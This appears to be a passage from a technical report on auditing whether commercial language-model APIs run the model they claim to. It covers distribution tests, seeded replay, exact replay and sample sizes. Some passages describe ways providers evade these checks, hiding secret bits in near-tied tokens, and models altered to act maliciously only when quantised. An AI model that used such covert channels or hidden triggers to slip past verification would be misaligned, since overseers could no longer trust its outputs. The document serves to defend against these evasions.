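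CESM's engineers publish a summary of the accepted ensemble with each version, and anyone can search the code after a failure. A language model's provider, however, may withdraw the old version without warning, so the bank has to collect its accepted replies while that version is still available. The provider could also recognise the test questions and treat them differently, which a CESM developer has no reason to do.

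In both fields, a pass shows only that the new version is consistent with the accepted one, which may itself be wrong. Climate modellers use other methods to compare their models with the real world. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), for example, includes a check of whether the observed climate could plausibly be another run from a model's ensemble.

In *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling*, Altuntas, Baker and colleagues (2025) point out that many changes to a climate model, such as adding a new physical process, are supposed to alter its results. A consistency test suits changes that should make no difference, such as a new compiler. For a bank, the equivalent changes are new chips or new serving software. When the provider releases a better model, the bank should expect it to fail a sensitive enough consistency test and will have to judge the new replies on their merits.

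## Testing whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution

When the validator compares averages from the bank's assistant before and after a move, such as length, refusals and missing deadlines, the comparison can miss a change that affects anything else. A two-sample test instead compares the texts themselves. The validator collects one set of runs from a trusted version and another from the service under test, then calculates whether both could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The basic version needs only outputs, so a customer can run it without access to the provider's servers.

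Several companies may sell access to the same open model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. Customers have reason to check whether a provider's outputs come from the same distribution as the original model's. To save money, a provider may quantise the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. It may also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that later identifies the text, or get a setting wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine providers and found that only two disclosed changes that could alter the outputs.

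### Measuring the distance between two sets of texts

Gao and colleagues' test starts with a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two texts are. Let X and X′ be independent runs from the reference distribution P, and Y and Y′ independent runs from the service's distribution Q. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If the distributions are the same, a text resembles the other set's texts as much as its own set's, and the MMD is zero. (Many authors call this quantity the squared MMD.)

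The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. It is closely related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which they differ.

k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

The test compares only replies to the same prompt and averages the results over the prompts.

Suppose the validator draws four replies from the trusted version and four from the service, each three tokens long. The trusted version returns "within 120 days" all four times. The service returns it once and "within 90 days" three times. Two identical replies have a similarity of 3, and two different ones have a similarity of 2. The average similarity is 3 within the trusted set. It is 2.5 within the service's set, where three of the six pairs match, and 2.25 between the sets, where 4 of the 16 pairs match. The estimated MMD is 3 + 2.5 − 2 × 2.25, or 1.

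To judge whether an MMD of 1 is large, the validator can use a permutation test. The test deals the eight replies at random into two sets of four and recalculates the MMD. If the two systems are the same, the real split is no different from a random deal. The p-value is the share of deals that give an MMD at least as large as the real one. Of the 70 possible deals, 10 put all three "90" replies in the same set, which gives an MMD of 1. The p-value is therefore 10/70, or 14%, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would not reject the service. If the service had returned "90" all four times, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 3%, and the test would have rejected it.

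A simpler kernel would score identical texts 1 and all others 0. With enough runs it would detect any difference between two distributions, but in a small sample of long replies there may be no identical texts at all. The Hamming kernel gives partial credit, so it needs fewer runs. Its disadvantage becomes clear when the MMD is written another way:

MMD = Σ_i Σ_v [P(token i is v) − Q(token i is v)]²

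The result depends only on how often each token v appears at each position i, not on which tokens appear together. Suppose a prompt asks for one type of card and its deadline. The trusted version returns "debit 120" half the time and "credit 60" the other half, while the service returns "debit 60" half the time and "credit 120" the other half. Both produce each word equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero even though the service has swapped the deadlines.

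### What the kernel test detects

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, comparing the full-precision versions with quantised and watermarked ones. Each model continued 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 runs per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test's median power was 77.4%.

The test's power varied widely between models. It detected 8-bit quantisation every time for Llama 3 70B but only 8% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the false alarm rate. It was also weak at distinguishing half precision (FP16) from the full 32-bit format. Changing the number format can alter many individual outputs, as Du and colleagues found, but it probably barely changes how often a model produces each output when sampling.

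Further training was easier to detect. Power exceeded 50% after only 42 training steps, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test always detected when one model replaced another, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial services, each pairing a provider with one of four Llama models. A service failed if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights, at a false alarm rate of 1%, in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven services failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. Every service from Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A bank could easily afford its own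 audit and would need one, because the 2024 results are weak evidence of what these companies serve now.

### Ranking one reply among many

A dishonest provider could notice the same prompt arriving ten times and use the genuine model for those requests only. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt once and taking the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The test uses the reference model's token probabilities, so the validator needs a copy of that model on a private server, which limits the test to open models.

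For each of 100 prompts, the validator draws one reply from the service and 100 from the reference model, and gives every reply a log-rank score. To calculate the score, the validator looks up each token's rank among the reference model's possible next tokens, where 1 is the most likely, and averages the logarithms of the ranks. In the earlier deadline example, "120" has rank 1 and contributes 0, "90" has rank 2 and contributes 0.69, and "60" has rank 3 and contributes 1.10. A high score means the reply contains tokens that are unlikely under the reference model.

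The validator then finds where the service's score falls among the m reference scores:

r = (number of lower reference scores + U × number of equal ones) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 60 of the 100 reference scores are lower, 20 are equal, and U is 0.5, then r is 0.70.

This is a rank histogram test, with the reference runs as the ensemble and the service's reply as the observation. If the service runs the reference model, r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the service tends to choose less likely words, the values collect near 1. Zhu and colleagues measure the departure from a flat histogram with the Cramér–von Mises test, which sorts the n values of r and compares them with evenly spaced ones:

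ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]²

With four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.46.

A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the substitute's share of replies from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over all the shares. A test that ignored the data and rejected 5% of services at random would score 0.05, and a perfect test would score close to 1. The kernel test used the same number of replies from the service, 100, with ten replies to each of ten prompts.

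| Substitute | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Same model with a hidden prompt that disables its safeguards (six cases) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

With only 100 replies, neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantisation. The rank test was better than the kernel test at detecting complete replacement of the model and fine-tuning, which it detected within one pass through 500 training examples. But it reduces each reply to a single number, so an unlikely word raises the score by the same amount whether it appears in a greeting or a deadline.

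Zhu and colleagues also repeated both tests many times on live services. At least 94% of the tests rejected Llama 3.2 3B from the providers Nebius and Novita. The kernel test rejected Mistral 7B from Hugging Face every time, while the rank test rejected it 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the kernel test rejected the service 21% of the time.

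Even when the only difference was the type of chip, the kernel test rejected the model 8% to 14% of the time and the rank test 6% to 9%, though both were set to a false alarm rate of 5%. A validator should therefore check a test's false alarm rate by running the test on two sets of outputs from the trusted version, as the climate modellers do.

### Testing against a written specification

A validator who could write down the reference distribution in full would need to sample only the service. Computer scientists call this problem identity testing. In *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025) extend it to distributions over strings of any length. They specify the reference as a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a weight on every move between them. The probability of a string is calculated by multiplying the weights along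 each path that spells it, then adding the products.

The distance between two distributions is the total difference between their probabilities:

‖P − Q‖₁ = Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

The L1 distance between two distributions ranges from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they have no outputs in common. To make the problem finite, the method finds a length θ beyond which the reference distribution puts less than ε/3 of its probability, where ε is the distance to detect. It then applies an existing test to the k strings of length θ or less.

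Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, give the number of runs needed, up to constant factors, as

N ≈ √k / ε² + (k / log k) × log(1/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of a wrong answer. With a vocabulary of two tokens and strings of up to ten, k is about 2,000. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, the formula gives about 5,300 runs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the same length, k is about 10^50 and the formula gives more than 10^48 runs.

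The theorem is also too strong. According to it, the test accepts any distribution closer than ε and rejects any that is further away, but no fixed number of runs can distinguish a distance just below ε from one just above it. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe their algorithm as separating ε from 5ε/3, which leaves a gap, but their theorem also uses ε for both. The proof sketch in the 2026 version has another problem. It derives a difference of less than ε/3 among short strings from a total distance below ε and a difference of at most 2ε/3 among long strings. But the long strings might not differ at all, in which case the short ones could account for the whole distance.

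In their 2026 work, Agarwal and colleagues also try to connect automata to real language models, which use a design called the transformer. They argue that a simpler kind of network can exactly reproduce the main step of a one-layer transformer, and that an automaton can approximate that network. The conversion needs a table with a row and a column for every string up to length θ, so the computation required grows exponentially with θ. They say this has kept them from trying it on real transformers, which have many layers.

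Identity testing becomes practical if a grader first sorts the replies into a few categories. If the bank extracts the deadline from each reply and specifies how often each of four values should appear, then k is 4 and the formula gives about 200 runs. But the bank would not need the new theory for this, because statisticians already had tests for distributions over a few categories.

### Testing which tools an agent chooses

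Text can be weak evidence of which model an agent uses. Some services return no text, only the agent's action, such as a call to a calendar program. Providers also often add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which change the wording of replies even if the model is genuine.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the agent's choice of tools instead. A task might ask a model to schedule a meeting and offer it three calendar tools that do the same job under different names. Models learn stable preferences among such tools in training. The test runs each of 20 tasks 50 times and shuffles the order of the tools. Each task has only a few possible answers, so the exact-match kernel works well. Apart from a scaling factor, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the shares of runs in which the trusted model and the service pick each tool. If the trusted model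 picks one of two tools in 80% of runs and the service picks it in 50%, that task contributes 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18.

Wang and colleagues' tool test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. The kernel test on text did equally well, and the rank test raised two false alarms. The tests differed more when the researchers gave five models three different system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer service prompt of about 50 tokens. Although the weights never changed, the kernel test rejected the model in 10 of 15 comparisons, the rank test in 8 and the tool test in only one. The five models were small, with fewer than two billion weights each, and 15 comparisons give only a rough estimate of the rates.

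The tests also gave different results for nine live services on OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many providers. Seven passed the tool test, two passed the rank test and one passed the kernel test. Five of the nine reported more prompt tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests that the providers added hidden instructions. Nobody outside the providers knows which models they were running, so these results cannot show which test was right.

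Some resellers appear to substitute models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues in which 11 of 24 resold services failed an identity check. In at least one case, the small open model GLM-4-9B had replaced GPT-5. The survey relied on text, so hidden instructions may explain some of the other failures.

Providers can evade the tool test too. In both substitutions that Wang and colleagues tried, a service passed if it used the genuine model for half its requests. They also trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices. It passed on the tasks it was trained on but failed on new ones, so a validator should keep some tasks secret.

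Wang and colleagues count every rejection caused by a system prompt as a false alarm, because the model is the same. A bank might disagree, because a hidden instruction to keep replies short could make the assistant leave out the deadline without affecting its choice of tools. The tests on text correctly detected that the output distribution had changed, but they could not show whether the change mattered.

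### Why equality is the wrong null hypothesis

The kernel, rank and tool tests all have the null hypothesis that the two distributions are exactly equal. This is almost never true of two real services, since their chips, software or prompts usually differ slightly. Given enough runs, a sensitive test will therefore reject a service for a harmless difference. A test with too few runs will miss a harmful difference, so a validator who wants a service to pass can collect less data.

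Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. The usual check is whether the result is indistinguishable from a model retrained without those examples. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) shows that this check can reject valid models. The researchers retrained an image classifier without ten of its training images and compared it with two other versions also trained without them. One had trained for half as many steps and the other had used a different batch size. Both were valid, since the ten images could not have influenced them, but the MMD test rejected them every time.

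Allowing a small difference between the models helped only partly. Ribero and colleagues' second test allows any set of outputs to be up to about 10.5% more likely under one model than under the other (a factor of e^0.1). It still rejected the model with half the training every time, and the one with a different batch size 40% of the time.

A third approach compares samples from the unlearned model, the original and the retrained version, and rejects the unlearned model only if it is closer to the original than to the retrained version. Both valid models passed this test every time. A bank could similarly check whether a new service is closer to the accepted assistant or to a version with a known fault. But a service could be closer to the accepted assistant and still be very different from it.

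An equivalence test deals with the problem more directly by reversing the burden of proof. The validator first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference to treat as harmless. The null hypothesis is that the real difference is at least that large, and the service passes only if the data give strong evidence against it. The validator can test this by calculating a confidence interval for the difference and checking that it lies entirely within the margin.

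Suppose the bank will accept a new service if its failure rate is at most one percentage point above the trusted version's. The table compares the two kinds of test, both at the 5% level. The upper limit is the largest increase in the failure rate that is plausible given the data. With 200 runs, this limit is only approximate.

| Runs of each version | Failures, trusted version | Failures, new service | Equality test | Upper limit on the increase | Equivalence test |
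|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 6 | Pass | 4.3 points | Fail |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | Pass | 1.6 points | Fail |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 | Pass | 0.5 points | Pass |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | Fail | 0.3 points | Pass |

In the first row, the new service failed three times as often but still passed the equality test, because the sample was too small to detect the difference. In the last row, the service failed the equality test because of a 0.2-point increase that the bank had already decided was harmless. In the second row, the service failed the equivalence test only because there was too little evidence, so a provider that wants approval has a reason to support more testing.

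The same method works for a distance such as the MMD, but shuffling the replies no longer gives the right p-value. Shuffling simulates identical systems, whereas the null hypothesis is now that the two systems differ by at least the margin. The validator can instead resample the runs many times to get a confidence interval for the distance. Validators who keep an equality test can still report the size of the difference alongside the p-value, as Rauba and colleagues do.

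### A working margin for Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has used a margin of this kind for its open model Kimi K2, which many other companies also serve. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company says that the model's performance was inconsistent across these vendors and that customers could not easily check this. Moonshot also sells access to the model, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with its competitors.

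Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's official service. The main measure is how well the two agree on when to call a tool. If both call one on TP requests, only the vendor does on FP and only the official service does on FN, the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Moonshot also ran its official service several times to see how much the score varied by chance. For the Kimi K2 Thinking model, the average was 76% and the lowest score was 75.81%, so Moonshot set the threshold for vendors at 73%. For an earlier version, 0905, the average was 84%, the lowest score was 82.71% and the threshold was 80%. In November 2025, two of the 14 other deployments of the Thinking model and two of the 15 other deployments of 0905 fell below their thresholds. One of these four, NovitaAI's, missed by less than a percentage point,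 which could be chance.

These thresholds are based on how much the official service varies, not on how much disagreement would harm a customer. They also cover only one measure. Of the 13 deployments of the earlier version that met the threshold, six formatted 24% to 28% of their tool calls incorrectly, while the official service made no such errors. Groq's deployment had the opposite problem, with no formatting errors but a score of only 69.52%.

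A vendor can get poor results without having substituted another model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that incorrect sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores users reported. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises using a version of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt. Moonshot's newer set of six checks includes maths problems with very long answers because these reveal faults that short tests miss. The kernel and rank tests mostly used replies of 30 to 50 tokens, so they could miss the same faults.

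### What a distance means for users

A margin on a failure rate is easy to interpret, because one extra percentage point means one more bad reply in every hundred. It is much harder to say how large an MMD a customer would notice. Gao and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of services with the differences in their accuracy on programming tasks. Distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). In some pairs, the distance was large even though both services almost always failed, because they failed in different ways. For example, one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense.

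With the Hamming kernel, a harmless change can also produce a much larger distance than a harmful one. Suppose the bank's trusted assistant always gives the same 50-token reply, which begins with "Hello" and includes the correct deadline of 120 days. One new version changes only "Hello" to "Hi". The frequencies of both words at that position change by 1, so the MMD is 1² + 1², or 2. Another version keeps "Hello" but gives the deadline as 60 days in 5% of replies, which could cost customers money. Its MMD is 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005. The distance for the new greeting is 400 times as large, so any margin that allowed it would also allow the wrong deadlines.

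Comparisons with known changes make a distance easier to judge. Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. A bank could measure how far its trusted assistant is from a quantised copy, or from one altered to omit the deadline in 2% of replies. If the faulty copy is no further away than a harmless one, the bank can't use the distance to decide whether a model is acceptably free of that fault. It would do better to set its margin on the failure rate and use the distance to detect changes that its graders don't look for.

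## Replaying outputs with a shared random seed

Distribution tests need many runs because two honest replies to the same prompt can differ by chance. Most of this variation comes from random numbers that the serving program generates from a seed. A validator who has the seed, the full prompt and the model's weights can generate the same numbers and work out, token by token, what the service should have written. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference".

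### How the seed picks a token

Instead of picking each token with a single random number, vLLM and most other modern serving programs use Gumbel-max sampling, which is faster on GPUs. The program draws a separate random number between 0 and 1, u_i, for every token i in the vocabulary. It converts each one into "Gumbel noise", adds the noise to the token's raw score z_i, and picks the token with the highest total:

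g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

total_i = z_i + T × g_i

As *MirrorMark* (2026) explains, this procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so customers get the same output distribution as with any other correct sampler. The same seed always produces the same noise, so if the validator's totals differ from the provider's, the scores must differ.

Suppose the bank's assistant is again about to state the deadline. The temperature is 1, and the three possible tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The validator recomputes the scores and the noise.

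| Token | Score | Noise | Total | Shortfall if the service returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | −0.12 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.70 |

The service should return "90". The Token-DiFR score is how far the total of the token it actually returned, c, falls short of the highest total:

score = max_i (z_i + T × g_i) − (z_c + T × g_c)

If the service returned "120", the shortfall would be 0.02. Rounding could easily explain that, because in Cooper and colleagues' tests a change of chip typically shifted the top token's lead by more than that. Returning "60" would give a shortfall of 1.70, which rounding could hardly explain, so it would suggest a different model, seed or setting. Many services also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. If the service returns a token that the validator's copy excludes, the shortfall is infinite, so the method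 caps it.

The validator feeds the provider's finished reply through the trusted model in one pass and gets the scores at every position. It then judges each token against the text that really came before it. If the validator generated a new reply instead, one harmless flip could change all the text after it. The single pass is also faster, since a model typically processes existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text.

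### Setting the threshold

A single token is weak evidence, so the validator averages the scores over a batch of tokens. To set a threshold for this average, the validator first runs the declared model on trusted machines, scores those outputs in the same way and divides them into batches of the same size. The threshold could be the average that only 1% of these trusted batches exceed. A service fails if its batch's average is above the threshold.

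Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with between 8 and 30 billion weights. They report that over 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and validator, although their detailed results range from 95% to nearly 100% across honest set-ups. A model quantised to 4 bits still matched on 92% to 93% of tokens. Even a service using the wrong seed matched on 76% to 85%, because the model often gives one token such a high probability that the noise doesn't change the choice. The validator therefore relies on the size and number of the mismatches over a long stretch of text.

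The usual measure of such a test is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit quantisation of the largest model, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens, about the length of one long reply. A stricter version of the AUC, which counts only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%, was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000.

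Smaller faults took more text to detect. When the model's working memory of earlier tokens, the KV cache, was stored in 8 bits instead of 16, the AUC on the stricter measure was 0.93 with 3,000 tokens and 1.000 with 10,000. The rank and kernel tests mostly missed 8-bit quantisation of the weights with 100 short replies, which also add up to a few thousand tokens. The comparison is rough because the models and faults were different, but it suggests that knowing the seed makes each token much more informative.

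A validator who doesn't know what fault to expect may need more text than these figures indicate. A low cap on large shortfalls worked better for quantisation and a high one for rare bugs, and choosing the cap well sometimes reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several versions of the score at once, which takes almost no extra computation once the validator has the model's scores, though each extra version adds another chance of a false alarm.

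### Different chips widen the tolerance

A validator may want to accept honest providers that use different types of chip. The simplest way is to pool the chips' scores before setting the threshold, but the threshold then has to allow for the noisiest chip. Pooling made almost no difference for the two smaller models but a large difference for the largest, a mixture-of-experts model. Its token scores had a standard deviation of 0.02 when the provider and the validator both used NVIDIA's H200 chip, and 0.25 in one set-up where the provider used the older A100.

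When the two types of chip were pooled, the averaged score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. It also missed a simulated bug that made the program choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. When the validator's equipment matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both. In the pooled test, counting only the largest shortfalls detected the bug with 10,000 tokens.

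What belongs in the pool is partly a matter of judgement. An honest copy of the largest model running on Hugging Face's software had an average score of 0.06, higher than the 4-bit version's 0.05, leaving out tokens that the validator's copy would have excluded. Karvonen and colleagues judged this too much variation and left that software out of their main pool. They also suggest a simpler approach, in which the validator makes a small deliberate change to one trusted set-up, such as using an 8-bit KV cache, and fails any service that differs from the original by more than the changed version does. This limit works like an equivalence margin, but it is based on a familiar technical change rather than on harm to customers.

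The trusted version must also run at the precision the provider declares. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* studied models that an attacker had altered to behave normally at full precision but maliciously once quantised. Token-DiFR flagged even honest 4-bit services as malicious when it used a full-precision reference. With an honest 4-bit baseline, it raised no false alarms and still caught every altered model.

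### Comparing the model's internal numbers

A matching token reveals very little about how the provider computed it. Activation-DiFR, a second test from Karvonen and colleagues, compares activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers that a model computes before it scores the next token. Sending all of them would take too much data. The provider instead multiplies the list of activations, a, by a random matrix, P, which both sides generate from a shared seed. This reduces the list to a short fingerprint of perhaps 8 or 32 numbers. The validator computes a fingerprint from its own activations, â, and measures the distance between the two:

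distance = |Pa − Pâ|

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so very different activations almost always have different fingerprints. The fingerprints carry information even when the tokens match, so the test needs far less text. Its AUC was 0.9997 with two tokens for 4-bit quantisation of the largest model, and 1.000 with 16 tokens for the 8-bit KV cache.

Activation-DiFR does not check the sampling, so it needs no sampling seed. A provider could write any text it liked, run the declared model over that text and send perfect fingerprints, though this would save no money because the provider would still have to run the model. In the experiments, Activation-DiFR was almost no better than chance at detecting a wrong sampling seed at false alarm rates below 1%.

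### What each kind of test requires

| | Kernel and rank tests | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Trusted outputs for the kernel test; the weights for the rank test | The weights, full prompt, sampling method and seed | The weights, full prompt and fingerprints from the provider |
| Work for the validator | Several runs per prompt, or about 100 trusted replies to each | One pass over each reply | One pass over each reply |
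| What a match supports | The service's outputs have roughly the right distribution | The declared model and settings produced this text | The declared model processed this text |
| What a provider could still do | Return any texts with the right statistics | Choose between tokens that are nearly tied | Choose the text freely |

A provider can easily exploit the freedom that distribution tests leave. One simple test measures how unlikely the provider's text is, on average, under the trusted model. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider could run a 4-bit model and lower the temperature slightly until this average looked right, which reduced the test to near chance. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model, because changing the temperature doesn't make the provider's tokens match those the trusted model generates with the shared seed. The customer should choose the seed, because a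 provider who chose it could try many seeds and keep whichever reply it preferred.

Seeds are unnecessary at a temperature of zero, where the service should always return the top-scoring token, so a customer can run Token-DiFR alone. A customer can also run the kernel test alone, and *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for commercial AI services, finds no other check of that kind in the work it covers. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR at temperature zero on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's and Silicon Flow's scores were consistent with the number formats they advertised. The other three diverged more, but at least two, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

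A dishonest provider could run the genuine model only when a customer asks for a temperature of zero. Some services don't allow that setting; Moonshot AI, for example, requires a temperature of 1.0 in Kimi's thinking mode. Its programme for checking other vendors uses benchmark scores rather than replay, and a full round takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

If a provider won't share seeds, a validator with the weights can still use a distribution test that allows for differences between honest services. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates one temperature for a whole batch of replies, then counts the replies that are still unusually improbable under the declared model. It flagged each of 26 apparently honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 replies, the test usually detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model, for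 less than 16 cents. After Mei and colleagues adjusted the rank and kernel tests to tolerate the same honest variation, those tests detected none of these substitutions. But the new test had almost no power to detect one service that was running the previous version of the declared model, at least on long replies.

### From close matches to exact ones

Because Token-DiFR tolerates small mismatches, a provider could hide a message in near-ties. In the deadline example, both "120" and "90" would pass, so the provider could send one secret bit by choosing between them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that statistical checks can limit such hidden channels but never close them. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is interested in verifying AI agreements between rival countries.

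Cankaya's solution is for the provider to log everything that affects rounding, namely the chip type, the exact weights, how the model is split across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. The validator can then reproduce the computation to the last bit, so any mismatch is a failure. The provider can keep its fast standard kernels, or use batch-invariant ones and not log the batch size. The validator doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program that simulates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. The method fails when a kernel adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which Cankaya found only in some heavily quantised models, including Kimi K2 Thinking.

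Exact replay is slow without GPUs, but the validator can check a random sample. If a share p of the provider's records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among k is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 0.1% of records false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of catching the provider.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that already uses exact replay. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, chip type, software and seed. If anyone disputes the result, other operators rerun the request and compare the bytes, and a provider whose output doesn't match loses its deposit. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a rerun, but they are still far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights.

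### A correct computation can give a wrong answer

In the deadline example, the service gets a perfect score for giving the customer the wrong answer, "90 days", and a slightly worse score for the correct answer, "120 days". Replay checks whether the provider performed the declared computation. Like an exact rerun, it cannot show whether the model behaves acceptably.

Replay can still make a test of behaviour more useful. Suppose the validator measures an acceptable failure rate on a trusted copy of the assistant. If replay then shows that the live service performs the same computation with the same settings, that rate should apply there too, as long as customers ask the kinds of questions that were in the test. Without this check, the validator would not know whether the provider had replaced the tested model.

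The bank can make this link itself only if it has the weights, which providers of closed models keep secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes solving this with protected hardware that can prove which program it is running. An auditing program tests the secret weights on a benchmark, such as one for resistance to malicious instructions, and issues a certificate that ties the scores to a digital fingerprint of the weights. The live server then reports the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded. A customer can confirm that the fingerprints match without seeing the weights, but learns only about the behaviour the benchmark measured, so the bank would need a certificate for a test that counts missing deadlines.

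## How many prompts and runs an acceptance decision needs

The earlier test with 200 questions usually passed an assistant that failed exactly 1% of the time, the most the bank allows. To get evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the bank has to start, as in an equivalence test, by assuming that the assistant fails at least 1% of the time, and accept the assistant only if the results are strong evidence against that assumption.

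### Deriving the sample size

The simplest test of this kind allows no failures at all. If each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n replies are all good with probability (1 − p)^n. The bank wants this to be at most 5% when p is 1%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The bank therefore needs 299 good replies in a row. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the same number, because ln 0.05 is almost −3.

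One unlucky reply fails the whole test, so the bank may prefer a larger test that tolerates a few failures. With up to c failures allowed, n has to satisfy

Σ_{i=0}^{c} C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) ≤ 0.05

At a limit of 1%, this takes 473 replies if the bank allows one failure and 628 if it allows two.

Factory inspectors who accept or reject goods from a sample distinguish two risks of error. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a system that is just bad enough that it should be rejected. The producer's risk, or false alarm rate, is the probability of rejecting a good system. All the tests above hold the consumer's risk to 5%, but their producer's risks differ widely.

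| Replies | Failures allowed | Passes with a true rate of 1% | Fails with a true rate of 0.5% | Fails with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 78% | 26% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 68% | 8% |
| 628 | 2 | 5.0% | 61% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 3.8% | 21% | Under 0.1% |

An assistant with a tenth of the allowed failure rate still fails a 299-reply test about one time in four. An assistant with half the allowed failure rate is more likely to fail than pass each of the three smaller tests. Its developer can either improve it or run a test of around 2,000 replies.

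### More prompts or more runs

These calculations assume independent replies, but repeated runs of one prompt do not provide independent evidence about other prompts. Suppose 1% of customers' questions always get a bad reply and the rest always get a good one. A validator who draws 300 questions and runs each once will miss the fault 5% of the time. Drawing 30 questions and running each ten times also produces 300 replies, but the validator will then miss the fault 74% of the time (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74).

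The variance of an average score shows how much each kind of repetition helps. Let B be the variance between prompts, which measures how much their long-run scores differ, and W the average variance between runs of the same prompt. With m prompts and k runs of each,

variance of the mean = B/m + W/(mk)

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second. Suppose the bank also grades replies for clarity, and 80% are clear, with B = 0.12 and W = 0.04.

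| Prompts | Runs of each | Total replies | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.040 |
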